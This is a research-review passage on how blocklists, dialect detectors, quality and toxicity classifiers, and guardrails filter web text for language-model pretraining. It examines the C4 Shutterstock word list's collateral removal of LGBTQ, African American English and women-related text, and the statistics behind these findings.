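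Even so, the filter worked as the team intended. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and tested them with multiple-choice questions on subjects related to biological threats. They set aside questions that other models could answer from the options alone. On the rest, the unfiltered model got 43% right and the filtered ones about 34 or 35%, compared with 25% for guessing. In a harder format that didn't show the options side by side, the filtered models scored close to chance.

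The team tried to remove the difference by retraining the models on about 300 million tokens of the missing material, in 10,000 steps, but the filtered models still resisted this retraining far better than models whose developers had relied on safety training after pretraining. Scores on unrelated subjects stayed about the same. Those tests cover general knowledge and common sense, however, so they could easily miss a gap in the model's knowledge of, say, the social history of the pandemic.

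The filtered models could still use hazardous information when someone put it in the prompt. A separate training method made this harder, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the relevant text. The experiment is good evidence that a crude list can keep a narrow body of technical knowledge out of a model. It is much weaker evidence that a list would work on insults or attitudes, which a model can pick up from text without distinctive words.

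### Lists from a government

Developers also take lists from public authorities. When preparing training data for the model TildeOpen, Bergmanis and colleagues at the Latvian company Tilde blocked websites that Latvia's media regulator, the National Electronic Mass Media Council, had banned for spreading propaganda and false information. The regulator drew up its list to restrict which websites people in Latvia can visit.

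The team still found pro-Russian and anti-Ukrainian propaganda in the remaining Russian text, so they also filtered it by topic. They used a statistical method to sort the documents into 200 groups by which words tended to occur together, then removed every group whose typical words concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT matters. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

The filter was meant to remove hostile propaganda, but filtering by topic can't separate a state broadcaster's attack on gay people from a gay Russian's account of their own life, or a denial of a massacre from a historian's description of it. Bergmanis and colleagues do not report how much of the removed text was propaganda. The filter also applied only to Russian, so the model could still learn about these subjects from text in 33 other languages, mostly by writers outside Russia. The choice is understandable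 for a Latvian company in wartime, but it probably harms Russian speakers who disagree with their government, whose writing is the best available answer to the propaganda.

China's security standard for generative AI requires companies to maintain keyword libraries. The state sets conditions for these lists, but each company compiles its own.

### Which models have a list with a known author

We can name at least some of the people or organizations who wrote the lists for several open models. Shutterstock and its volunteers wrote T5's word list. Falcon's site list came from Prigent and the Toulouse contributors, and Penedo's team corrected it and wrote a separate list of words to look for in web addresses. Lucie's makers used lists from Toulouse and C4. For TildeOpen, Bergmanis and colleagues identify the Latvian regulator but not the other public lists they used.

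The public can't inspect the filters used for the best-known commercial models. The survey by Stranisci and Hardmeier found no description of a filtering method for GPT-4, Claude or Grok-2, and only a reference to company policy for Gemini. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that several leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, had begun to mention filtering harmful material from training data, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, or how they checked the result.

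Both reviews are older than the leading models of 2026. The 2026 papers that identify their lists, including *TildeOpen LLM* and *FLUX*, come from much smaller projects. A large commercial model's list could come from the company's policy staff, a contractor, a volunteer in Toulouse or another language model, and users cannot find out which.

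## What did the list remove from C4?

Anyone can examine the pages that C4's word list removed, which is unusual. Knowing Machines reports that Google's lawyers would not let the T5 team release the corpus, so the team released the code for building it. *Documenting the English Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021), the preprint of *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, compares three versions of the corpus. The first is the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl with only the test for English applied, the second has every filter except the word list, and the third has every filter, as in Google's own C4.

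### The corpus with and without the list

The two filtered versions differ in a single setting, so the difference between them measures the list alone. The dataset card at Hugging Face gives exact counts: 393.8 million pages without the list and 365.2 million with it. The list therefore removed 28.6 million pages, or 7.3%. (The paper's rounded figures give about 8%.)

The list removed a much larger share of the tokens (21%) than of the pages, because the removed pages were long. Based on exact page counts, they averaged nearly 1,500 tokens, compared with 430 for kept pages. The loss in file size was similar, at 19.5% of the bytes.

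The other filters together cut the snapshot from 1.06 billion pages to 393.8 million, a loss of 671 million, or more than 23 pages for every one that the list removed. They target broken sentences, computer code and repeated text, so they also remove a good deal of pornography incidentally. For example, they remove a page of video titles with no full stops, whatever its subject. Such a page is missing from both versions of the corpus and is not among the 28.6 million pages that the list removed.

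The pages studied contained a listed word but passed C4's other rules, and each had several proper sentences. Among all pages with listed words on the raw web, a larger share would probably be pornographic. But the pages studied are the right ones for judging what the list removed that C4's other rules did not.

The separation is not quite perfect, because C4's program deletes repeated passages after applying the word list. Restoring a removed page can therefore make the program delete a passage from another page that shares it. This probably changes the totals very little.

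### What the removed pages were about

The 28.6 million pages were too many to read, so Dodge and colleagues took a random sample of 100,000 and had a program group them by vocabulary. The program scored every word for each page, giving high scores to words that the page used often and few other pages used. It then compressed these scores into a shorter set of numbers and grouped the pages with k-means, a standard method that places a chosen number of centre points, here 50, and assigns each page to the nearest one. The method then moves each centre to the middle of its pages and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing.

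Only 16 of the 50 groups were largely sexual, and they held 31% of the pages. Other groups concerned science, medicine, law, politics, religion, gaming and infant care, the last probably because "nipple" is on the list. If the sample is typical, the list removed about 9 million pages in the sexual groups and nearly 20 million in the rest.

Not all of those 20 million were harmless. Some groups mentioned in an appendix to the paper consisted of hate speech, which Google's engineers also wanted to remove. Because the groups were based on vocabulary, they could also mix different kinds of text. Spam for erection pills could be grouped with health pages, and a sex education leaflet with pornography.

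Because the sample is so large, sampling error is only about 0.3 percentage points either way. The larger uncertainty comes from classifying whole groups of pages as sexual or not, and a different number of groups would have given a somewhat different percentage. The analysis is good evidence that the list removed a great many pages on ordinary subjects, but weaker evidence of the list's accuracy, because nobody classified the pages one by one.

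### Which identities the removed pages mentioned

Dodge and colleagues next looked for mentions of particular groups of people. They wrote 22 search patterns for words about gender, sexual orientation, race and religion, such as "lesbian", "Muslim", "women" and "white", and measured how strongly each one went together with removal. Their measure was pointwise mutual information, or PMI, which compares how often two things happen together with how often they would do so by chance:

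PMI = log₂ [ P(word and removal) / (P(word) × P(removal)) ]

Here P is the share of all pages. In an invented collection of 1,000 pages, a filter removes 80. If 50 pages contain a certain word and that word is unrelated to removal, the filter should remove about 8% of them, or 4. If it removes 16, that is four times the expected number, and the PMI is 2, because 2² = 4. The table adds two more invented words.

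| | Pages with the word | Expected removals | Actual removals | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word A | 50 | 4 | 16 | 2 |
| Word B | 200 | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| Word C | 100 | 8 | 4 | −1 |

The filter removes 16 pages with word A and 16 with word B, but only A has a positive PMI score, because PMI depends on the rate of removal rather than the number of pages removed. For a single filter, ranking words by PMI gives the same order as ranking them by removal rate, which is 32% for A, 8% for B and 4% for C.

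In C4, "lesbian", "gay", "heterosexual", "homosexual" and "bisexual" had the highest scores, and words for racial and ethnic groups scored lower. Neither "lesbian" nor "gay" is on the English list, so other words on the same pages must have triggered the removals. The high score for "heterosexual" also suggests this. A page that discusses sexual orientation is likely to contain the word "sex", if only in "same-sex".

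The comparison with race is less reliable, because several of the search patterns match words with other common meanings. "Black" also appears in recipes for black beans and "white" in advice on white paint, and the list is unlikely to remove either page. Such pages pull the scores for the racial words toward the average and may hide a stronger link between removal and writing about Black people. "Straight" has the same problem, but "lesbian" has almost no other meaning, so its score is much more reliable. The patterns also omit "queer", a word that many LGBTQ people use for themselves.

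PMI is also limited because pornographic sites use "lesbian" and "gay" to label their videos. That alone would produce a high score, even if the list removed no news stories or memoirs.

### Reading the pages by hand

Dodge and colleagues read a random sample of removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay". They judged 22% of the pages with "lesbian" and 36% of those with "gay" to be "non-offensive or non-sexual", which presumably means neither offensive nor sexual. Several were about same-sex marriage or dating. They report a sample of 50 pages, and the percentages fit 50 pages for each word, which would be 11 pages for "lesbian" and 18 for "gay".

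The samples are small, so the 95% intervals are wide, running from about 13% to 35% for "lesbian" and from about 24% to 50% for "gay". They overlap considerably, so the data does not establish that the list treated one word worse than the other. The result also depends on how the readers distinguished frank pages from sexual ones, and the paper does not describe a rule for that.

In this study, the list's critics themselves judged 78% of the removed pages with "lesbian" and 64% of those with "gay" to be offensive or sexual. People who cite the study against the list often leave out these figures. Given the intervals, harmless pages could make up half of the removed pages with "gay", but not half of those with "lesbian".

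The check shows collateral removal, the loss of text that the filter's makers did not intend to catch. It can't show what share of the harmless writing about gay people was removed, because that depends on how much of it stayed in the corpus. Suppose that 1,000 pages mention "gay" and the list removes 300 of them. At 36%, 108 of the 300 are harmless. If the 700 kept pages are also harmless, the list has removed 108 of 808 harmless pages, or 13%. If it had removed 100 pages instead of 300, the loss would be only 4%. A hand check of the kept pages would have shown how many of them were harmless.

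### Whose English the list removed

Dodge and colleagues also wanted to know whether the list removed more writing by minorities. They thought that guessing the identity of each page's author was neither feasible nor ethical, so they used an existing detector to measure the dialect of the text instead. Many Black Americans speak one such dialect, African American English (AAE), which has its own rules of grammar. In "I be tripping", for example, "be" marks something that happens regularly.

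Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016), in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, had built the detector from 59.2 million tweets that 2.8 million people in the United States sent in 2013. They used each tweet's location to match it to a census area, typically of 600 to 3,000 people, and recorded what share of the residents were white, Black, Hispanic or Asian. They then trained a statistical model to learn a vocabulary for each of the four groups. The model assumed that people tend to use the vocabularies of the groups in their neighbourhood, but allowed any single message to differ. Given a new text, it estimates how much of the text fits each vocabulary.

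The model picks up real features of the dialect, even though it doesn't use word order or grammar. Blodgett and colleagues found the "be" of "I be tripping" about 12 times as often in tweets from users the model matched with the African American vocabulary as in tweets from users it matched with the white vocabulary.

Dodge and colleagues ran the detector on every page in both versions of C4 and gave each page the label with the highest probability. The table shows their removal rates. The last column is an estimate based on the rates, the shares and the size of C4.

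| Label | Share of C4 | Removal rate | Pages removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| African American English | 0.07% | 42% | about 185,000 |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 0.09% | 32% | about 155,000 |
| White-aligned English | 97.8% | 6.2% | about 23.6 million |
| Other English | about 2% | 7.2% | about 0.6 million |

A page labelled African American English (AAE) was nearly seven times as likely to be removed as one labelled white-aligned. Under the removal formula, listed words would have to be eight or nine times as common in AAE to produce that gap between pages of equal length. That is plausible, because the list includes the reclaimed form of the n-word. Dodge and colleagues cite research in which people found this word less offensive when a Black speaker used it than when a white speaker did.

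Well over nine-tenths of the removed pages were in white-aligned English, so the page totals don't show the list's effect on AAE. The list was also not the main reason AAE is scarce in C4. Without it, pages labelled AAE would have made up about 0.11% of the corpus instead of 0.07%. The rest of the shortage comes from what people publish on the web, C4's other filters and what the detector can recognise.

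The published rates are slightly inconsistent. Weighted by the size of each group, they average 6.3%, but the list removed 7.3% of all pages. The difference is about 4 million pages, perhaps because the detector could not label them. Even if all of them were in white-aligned English, the removal rate for that group would rise only to about 7%, still below the rate for AAE.

### How far to trust the dialect labels

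A more serious worry is that the detector and the list may respond to the same words. Blodgett and colleagues found altered spellings of swear words, such as "bxtch", among the words most typical of the detector's African American vocabulary. If swearing counts as a sign of AAE, a page full of it is more likely both to get the AAE label and to contain a listed word, whoever wrote it. Some of the 42% could then result from how the detector works. Deleting the listed words from each page before running the detector would show how much, but Dodge and colleagues do not report such a test.

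The detector was also trained on casual tweets that averaged about nine words, whereas C4's pages run to hundreds. Its makers had excluded tweets with web links and tweets from accounts with 1,000 or more followers, to keep the sample conversational. A long article in standard English that quotes several people speaking AAE would probably get the white-aligned label, so its removal would not count toward the 42%. When Deas and colleagues repeated the analysis in 2025, the list removed 37% of the pages labelled AAE (447,032 fell to 280,604), but native speakers found features of AAE in fewer than half of the labelled texts they checked.

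The figure for Hispanic-aligned English needs even more caution. An early version of the detector had only two categories, and it put Spanish words in the African American vocabulary. Adding categories for Hispanic and Asian residents fixed this, but the Spanish words then moved to the Asian category, along with other foreign languages. Blodgett and colleagues were unsure what either new category represented, so they used only the African American and white categories to build their collections of tweets for studying dialect. The Hispanic category tracked the census figures closely, so it picked up something about how people wrote in Hispanic neighbourhoods, but it may not recognise a Hispanic variety of English on a web page.

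None of these labels shows who wrote a document, because many Black Americans write standard English online and plenty of other people borrow words from AAE. Dodge and colleagues chose their method for this reason, yet their discussion refers to documents "associated with Black and Hispanic authors", which goes further than a comparison of vocabularies allows. Their evidence supports the narrower claim that the list removed text with an African American vocabulary at a much higher rate than other text. The direction is probably right, given what is on the list, but the exact figure of 42% is less certain than people usually assume.

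### The advice against blocklists, and the case for this one

Dodge and colleagues conclude from these results that developers should not use blocklists to filter text from the web. They make the familiar objection that a list cannot judge context, but they also expect a model trained without the removed text to do badly on writing by and about minorities, who would then benefit less from services such as translation and search. They call this an allocational harm, meaning the unfair distribution of something useful. They did not test this prediction by training models with and without the list.

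They also recommend that anyone who releases a web corpus describe both the text they removed and the text they kept. This is sound advice even for a developer who keeps the blocklist. The measurements above would have been impossible without the second version of C4.

A defender of the list could point to the same study. The list removed 7.3% of the pages, including something like 9 million in sexual groups and more in groups of hate speech. The hand check also found that the pages most often cited as wrongly removed were mostly offensive or sexual.

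Words on the list are also rare in the pages that remained. T5 reads text in fragments taken from a fixed vocabulary of 32,000, which its makers derived largely from the filtered English pages. "Sex" was so rare in those pages that it did not get an entry, so T5 reads it as "s" followed by "ex". The 72,000 remaining instances of "swastika" make up only about one in every two million tokens.

*Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) provides some outside support. It used GPT-4 Omni, an OpenAI model, to label a million pages each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb. The labels separate toxic pages, which promote something harmful, from pages that only discuss it, such as a news report on a riot or a guide to treating an eating disorder. Toxic pages made up between 2.1% and 4.1% of the text, with C4 at the low end. The labels are reasonably accurate. On 491 pages that experts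 also judged, 87% of the pages the model labelled toxic were toxic, and it found 79% of the toxic pages.

This is weaker support than it first appears. The low figure reflects everything Google did to clean C4, and the other filters removed far more pages than the list did. Even at 2.1%, C4 would still hold about 7.7 million toxic pages. The toxic category includes health misinformation and instructions for fraud, which no list of obscenities could be expected to catch. But hate speech was one of Google's targets, and the *Washington Post* investigation that Knowing Machines describes found text in C4 from sites linked to white supremacists and to campaigns against transgender people. Mendu and colleagues themselves cite the Shutterstock list as a tool with serious limits, because keyword filters fail to separate harmful pages from useful discussion of the same subjects.

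The defence is therefore strongest for pornography, but for each page the list removed from a sexual group, it also removed about two from groups on other subjects.

Researchers could test the list's benefits directly by applying the same toxicity labels to C4 with and without the list. The Allen Institute for AI offers both versions for download, at 305 and 380 gigabytes, so any laboratory with enough storage could count how many of the 28.6 million pages the list removed were toxic, how many discussed a harmful subject for good reason, and how many were unrelated to any harmful subject.

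## Do later filters remove the same kinds of text?

The Shutterstock list is unusual, and the makers of most later corpora have used other tools, so the losses in C4 could be specific to that list. Researchers have since tested other word lists, toxicity classifiers, quality filters and guardrails on web text to see whose dialects, names and websites they flag.

### African American English in twelve corpora

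Deas and colleagues ran 12 open corpora, or samples of the largest ones, through the dialect detector that Dodge and colleagues had used on C4. The table gives the share of documents whose most likely label was African American English (AAE) in nine of these corpora and in the version of C4 made without the word list.

| Corpus | Labelled AAE | How its makers chose the text |
|---|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 | 0.18% | Very little filtering |
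| RefinedWeb | 0.12% | Site list, but no word list for page text |
| Dolma | 0.12% | Toxicity classifiers, among other filters |
| C4 without the word list | 0.11% | C4's other rules |
| The Pile | 0.08% | Quality classifier for its web pages |
| C4 | 0.07% | C4's rules and the Shutterstock list |
| FineWeb | 0.03% | Most of C4's rules, without the word list |
| OpenWebText | 0.03% | Pages that Reddit users linked to with approval |
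| RedPajama, first version | 0.007% | Classifier for resemblance to Wikipedia |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.0009% | Classifier for educational value |

The top figure is rough. Its margin of error is half its size, and the raw counts printed beside it would give 0.39%.

Dropping a blocklist evidently doesn't guarantee that AAE survives the rest of the cleaning. RefinedWeb and FineWeb both leave out the list used in C4. AAE has about the same share in RefinedWeb as in C4 without the list, which is consistent with the list being the main problem, but its share in FineWeb is smaller than in C4 with the list.

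The share of AAE falls most sharply in FineWeb-Edu, a subset of FineWeb selected for educational value. It is about one-thirtieth of the share in FineWeb, whereas the Shutterstock list cut the share in C4 by about a third. The filter may not be biased against AAE specifically, since a filter for textbook prose discards informal writing in any dialect. But a model trained on the filtered text still gets less AAE, even though the filter doesn't use a list of offensive words.

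The list also changed the mix of AAE grammar in C4. Deas and colleagues used a second program that recognises 17 constructions, such as leaving out "is" ("he running") and using several negatives in one clause. Every construction became rarer after filtering, but some declined more than others. Leaving out "is" was the most common construction in the unfiltered text but ranked much lower in the filtered text. Because speakers in different regions and social classes use these constructions at different rates, the researchers suggest that the list may affect some groups of AAE speakers, such as Southern or working-class ones, more than others. This is a reasonable guess, but they had no information about who wrote the pages.

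### What the detector labels as AAE

All these shares depend on a detector trained on tweets. To check it, Deas and colleagues asked three native speakers of AAE, all with some training in linguistics, to read texts from C4 that the detector had labelled as AAE. The detector did poorly, and it did worse on texts to which it gave higher probabilities of being AAE. The readers found features of AAE in 44.7% of the texts with a probability between 50% and 60%, but in only 23% of those with a probability of 90% or more.

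Many of the mislabelled pages were lists of search terms and musicians' names. The detector treats "Lil Wayne" as strong evidence of AAE, so it rates a page that repeats the name fifty times for search engines as almost pure AAE. The readers also found other varieties of English, including a passage in Hawaiian Creole.

Even the texts with real features of African American English (AAE) were often not written by its speakers. The readers judged this to be the case for 51% of such texts left in C4. Most of these seemed to be machine-generated, and some were advertisements in which companies imitated Black slang. Song lyrics are also common. About 12% of the documents labelled AAE in C4 shared a run of at least eight tokens with a hip-hop lyric, and the true figure is probably higher because the search missed altered spellings.

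The readers also judged 28.9% of the AAE text left in C4 inappropriate for a language model to produce, and 24.5% likely to reinforce a stereotype. Both rates were higher without the list, so the list removed some text that these speakers would not have wanted. A lot of such text still got past the list because it used asterisks or changed spellings.

These two percentages are soft, because the readers rarely agreed. A common measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa:

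κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The readers reached 0.75 on whether a text had features of AAE, 0.19 on whether it was appropriate and −0.02 on stereotypes. Three people who speak the dialect and have studied language could not agree on which texts demean it, which suggests that an automatic filter may also struggle to identify them.

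### Sixteen automated filters

Deas and colleagues then tested 16 filters that developers use, or have considered using, in place of word lists. Some identify the language of a page. Others score its resemblance to Wikipedia or another reference, its toxicity or its educational value, and the newest use a large language model to rate it. The researchers ran the filters on pages from RedPajama-v2 that the detector had labelled AAE with a probability of at least 80%, and on an equal number that it had labelled White Mainstream English, their term for the variety associated with white Americans and with most of Wikipedia. Thirteen of the 16 filters gave the White Mainstream English pages a higher average score than the AAE pages.

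This is the best evidence that the C4 result was not specific to one list, but it is weaker than "13 of 16" sounds. A probability of 80% or more is the range in which native speakers recognised AAE least often in C4. If the RedPajama pages are similar, many of them are keyword lists, which a quality filter should mark down. The result also concerns average scores, so it doesn't show how many pages a developer would lose, which depends on the cut-off.

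The pages labelled AAE were also shorter, averaging 510 words or tokens compared with 785 for the others. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) found that quality classifiers can pick up features unrelated to quality, possibly including length, so the difference in length could explain part of the gap.

In a second experiment, the researchers used AAE from known sources (transcripts of conversations, song lyrics and tweets), which made the label much more reliable. Most of the filters favoured the transcripts, which are the closest of the three to everyday speech. The experiment had no matching set in White Mainstream English, so it shows which kind of AAE the filters favour, but not how they would treat a Black and a white speaker having the same conversation. Transcripts are also scarce on the web, so a filter that favours them has few to keep.

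### What counts as quality

Quality filters have a larger effect than word lists because they remove much more text. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) examines whose websites these filters remove, using what people say about themselves rather than guesses about their identity. The team collected 10.3 million "about me" and "about us" pages, extracted the topics, occupations and places that people gave for themselves, and ran six quality filters and four language filters on another page from each site. For the filters that give a score, the team simulated removing roughly the lowest-scoring 10% of pages, so a group that loses 20% of its pages is losing them at twice the average rate.

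The classifiers scored some subjects higher than others. One modelled on GPT-3's filter removed 33% of pages by home inspectors and 24% of those by realtors, but gave high scores to pages by news correspondents and game developers. A classifier trained on Wikipedia gave high scores to pages about universities, film and music. It also removed about a fifth of the pages by people who described themselves as "mama" or "momma". Pages by people in less prestigious occupations tended to score lower, though the relationship was weak.

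In the 16-filter test, two of the three filters that did not favour White Mainstream English used Wikipedia as their model of good text. Music may explain their results, because Wikipedia has a great many articles about musicians and the pages that the detector labels AAE are full of musicians' names. If so, these filters were responding to the subject and would not help AAE speakers writing about unrelated subjects.

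The filters removed organisations' pages at a higher rate than individuals'. Lucy and colleagues had expected the reverse, because organisations can afford editors. Gopher's rules, for example, removed 28.3% of organisations' pages and 25.9% of individuals'. They also removed 47% of pages in a group about women's fashion, compared with 19% in a group about law. The fashion pages were mostly product lists whose main content was pictures. So a filter can remove pages on a subject associated with women at a high rate for reasons that have little to do with women.

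Language filters removed English pages from Asia at the highest rates. One filter was 2.4 times as likely to remove an English page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. Some pages mixed English with another language, and others contained names of people, places and products that the program did not classify as English. *Dolma* (2024), which describes an open corpus from the Allen Institute for AI, reports a similar check in which the corpus's filter recognised every document in a collection of English from nine countries. But local experts had selected that text as English, and real web pages are messier. Dolma's filter also required only a 50% probability that a document was English, while C4's rule requires 99%.

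The *AboutMe* study did not look at race or gender, which people seldom state on such pages, and it did not test a blocklist. It cites two studies that come closer to measuring effects on social groups. In one, GPT-3's quality filter tended to give higher scores to high school newspapers from richer, better educated and more urban areas. In the other, a filter for pairs of images and captions removed data from LGBTQ people, older women and younger men at higher rates. A more recent review, *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), still lists minority dialects among the things that this kind of cleaning removes, based largely on the same earlier research.

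### Women and men

The most direct comparison for gender is the experimental half of *What Are They Filtering Out?*. Stranisci and Hardmeier took five samples of about 103,000 English documents each from an August 2024 Common Crawl snapshot. They used a program to find people's names and match them to Wikidata, the database that accompanies Wikipedia, which gave each person's gender and origin. The samples had an average of about 128,000 such mentions each. The researchers classed the people as Western or "post-colonial", a group that included ethnic minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. They then ran seven filters and counted the mentions each one removed.

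| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase list | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective (toxicity classifier) | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check (toxicity classifier) | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
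| Quality, modelled on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Quality, modelled on OpenWebText | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

The Shutterstock list removed mentions of Western women at nearly twice the rate for Western men. The ratio was higher for two of the three toxicity classifiers, at three times for Dolma's and about four times for profanity-check. But both classifiers removed far less overall, and the list was more than four times as likely as either to remove a mention of a Western woman.

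Filtering also changes the mix of people mentioned in the corpus. Before filtering, women made up 20.6% of the Western people mentioned, and none of the harm filters changes that share much. The percentages in the table imply that the Shutterstock list lowers it to 20.3% and Dolma's classifier to 20.5%. The quality filter modelled on OpenWebText raises it to 23.9%, because it removes a larger proportion of the men than of the women.

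Among Western women whose mentions a word list or toxicity classifier had flagged, the most common occupation was "pornographic actor", which was not among the five most common before filtering. For men, the occupations looked much the same before and after. Much of the gap may come from pornography, which the filters were meant to catch. Stranisci and Hardmeier accept that such removal isn't necessarily bad, but note that it affects very specific groups of people.

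The words that caused the removals show how crude the lists are. The most frequent match for the Shutterstock list was "dick", and some of the men whose text it removed may simply have had that name. The five most frequent matches for the Hatebase list included "of white" and "married to", so a filter using that list would remove many wedding announcements.

The same experiment suggests that developers can't replace these filters with quality filters, which can keep hateful text if it is well edited. Both quality filters kept a larger share of the sentences that another filter had flagged as harmful than of all sentences. The one modelled on Wikipedia kept about 90% of flagged sentences and 85% of all sentences, and the one modelled on OpenWebText kept 69% and 55%.

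### Transgender people and world regions

A follow-up study from June 2026, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, covers groups that a list of famous names would miss. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues searched web sentences for words about gender identity and nationality as well as for people's names. They compared four filters: the Shutterstock and Hatebase lists, Dolma's classifier, and HateBERT, a model trained on posts from Reddit communities that had been banned for abuse. They also ran three guardrails on the same sentences: Llama Guard from Meta, Qwen3Guard from Alibaba, and MD-Judge from academic work on safety tests. The table shows how often each system flagged each kind of sentence. It omits HateBERT, which flagged almost nothing.

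| System | Transgender | Cisgender | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock list | 76.8% | 48.5% | 61.4% | 47.3% |
| Hatebase list | 3.5% | 5.7% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 20.5% | 23.0% | 25.5% | 23.5% |
| Llama Guard | 38.1% | 21.5% | 30.1% | 19.4% |
| MD-Judge | 48.1% | 33.0% | 43.3% | 31.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 68.3% | 43.6% | 56.5% | 42.1% |

The researchers describe the rates in the table as rates among 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged. The first row therefore doesn't mean that the list removes three-quarters of all web text about transgender people. In the earlier experiment, on web pages from the same month, the same list removed only 2% to 4% of mentions.

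Rates like these can even mislead readers about which group the list affects more. Suppose 1,000 sentences mention transgender people, the filters flag 100 of them, and the list accounts for 77 of those. Suppose another 1,000 mention cisgender people (those who are not transgender), the filters flag 200, and the list accounts for 97. The list's rates among flagged sentences are 77% and 48.5%, much as in the table. Among all sentences, they are 7.7% and 9.7%, so the list affects the cisgender mentions more. These numbers are invented, and the list may well affect transgender mentions more in reality, but the published rates aren't enough to tell.

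The cisgender rates also look lower than they should, because they include sentences that no filter flagged. If every sentence had at least one flag, the four filters' rates would add up to at least 100% in each group. They add up to 100.9% for transgender mentions but only 77.3% for cisgender mentions, so at least a fifth of the cisgender mentions must have had no flag. Counting only flagged sentences would raise the list's cisgender rate from 48.5% to at least 63%. This correction would probably shrink the gap between the two groups, but might not eliminate it.

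The results for world regions call for even more caution. The Shutterstock list flagged 99.3% of sentences mentioning Central America, Qwen3Guard 98.7% and Llama Guard 95.9%, while Dolma's classifier flagged only 8.1%. Llama Guard flagged 6.5% of sentences mentioning Western Europe. Systems rarely agree so closely on varied text, which suggests that the sample had many near-identical sentences that happened to name a Central American country, perhaps from adverts for pornography or escorts. Someone would have to read the sentences to check.

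The comparison between systems is more reliable because it doesn't depend on how often each group appears. Across about 308,000 flagged and unflagged sentences, the word list from Shutterstock, a photo library, agreed with Qwen3Guard and MD-Judge more closely than the modern guardrail Llama Guard did. The list had a kappa of about 0.50 with each, while Llama Guard had 0.30 with Qwen3Guard and 0.34 with MD-Judge.

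Stranisci and colleagues take this as a sign that guardrails rely on the same words as blocklists. They may be right, but a guardrail that classified every sentence correctly would also flag much of the same text as the list, since both are meant to flag pornography. Separating the two explanations would require testing whether guardrails also flag harmless sentences that contain a listed word.

Guardrails flag some kinds of text that the filters do not. Of about 257,000 sentences that none of the four filters had flagged, each guardrail classified between 1.5% and 4.2% as unsafe. More than two-thirds of the sentences Llama Guard flagged concerned intellectual property or privacy, while nearly a quarter of those Qwen3Guard flagged concerned politically sensitive topics. The researchers gave the guardrails sentences from web pages as if a user had typed them, which is not how guardrails are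 normally used, so these rates are weak evidence of how often they interrupt real conversations.

### What two readers would have kept

In the 2026 study, two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences and said whether they would remove each one. They would have kept 88.5% of the text the filters had flagged and 91.3% of the text the guardrails had flagged.

These figures are not error rates, because the researchers chose the 500 sentences to over-represent cases where filters and guardrails disagreed, which would make any system look worse. The readers gave the same answer 85% of the time, but much of that agreement could be chance. Their kappa was only 0.46, which implies that they would have agreed about 72% of the time by chance, given how inclined they were to keep sentences.

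Some of the flagged sentences were plainly harmless. One came from an account of a Black woman who sang about sex in the 1970s, and another, flagged by Dolma's classifier, explained how doctors examine a wart. But the readers would also have kept an advert for call girls in Hyderabad because they thought sex workers might otherwise feel unrepresented, while the study counts a similar line about webcam performers among the sentences to remove. A developer could reasonably remove both. The readers' most common reason for keeping a sentence, that it gave practical information, is easier to defend.

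### Do classifiers judge better than a word list?

A toxicity classifier can take account of context, but the labels it learns from can be biased. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021) summarises the best-known evidence, from Maarten Sap and colleagues in 2019. Toxicity detectors associate features of African American English (AAE) with greater toxicity, so they suppress text by Black authors more often than text by others. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) found the same tendency in a classifier's scores for tweets sorted by dialect. A classifier trained on such labels can penalise a page for its grammar, which a word list does not do.

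Developers can test a classifier for this bias before they use it, as Dolma's did. They trained theirs on forum comments that people had labelled as toxic, obscene, threatening and so on, then ran it on Reddit communities devoted to particular countries. They assumed that people in these communities write in their country's variety of English and are about equally rude from one country to the next. The share of comments marked toxic differed by less than 5% between any two countries, and they concluded that the classifier had little or no bias.

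Few developers have published even this much, but the test was weak. It compared countries, so it could not detect a difference between Black and white Americans. A gap of almost five percentage points would also be large if only one comment in ten was marked toxic. Deas and colleagues included the same classifier among their 16 filters and found that it scored pages labelled AAE as more toxic than pages in White Mainstream English. It also removed Western women at three times the rate for Western men.

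Reclaimed slurs are the hardest case. For *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024), Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues turned tweets by people with non-binary pronouns in their profiles into 109 templates with a gap where the slur had been, then filled each gap with various slurs for LGBTQ people. Six transgender and non-binary readers judged 15.5% of the results harmful if a member of the insulted group had written them, and 82.4% harmful if an outsider had.

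The five models tested, two toxicity classifiers and three chatbot models (GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Mistral), hardly made that distinction. When the author was meant to be a member of the group, readers judged only 18% of the posts that GPT-3.5 flagged to be harmful, compared with 15.5% if it had flagged every post. The two toxicity classifiers also missed more than half of the harmful posts by outsiders.

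The models did no better when the wording showed that the author belonged to the group, as when someone writes "us". On these posts, 95% of what GPT-3.5 flagged was harmless. Telling the chatbot models who the author was helped only a little. Worked examples helped more, but most of the group members' posts that the models flagged were still harmless.

Dorn and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in the scores could be predicted from the slur alone. It was at most 5% for the human readers and at least 19% for the chatbot models without extra instructions. So the models did respond to context, but the word itself influenced their scores much more than it influenced the scores of people who know how the words are used.

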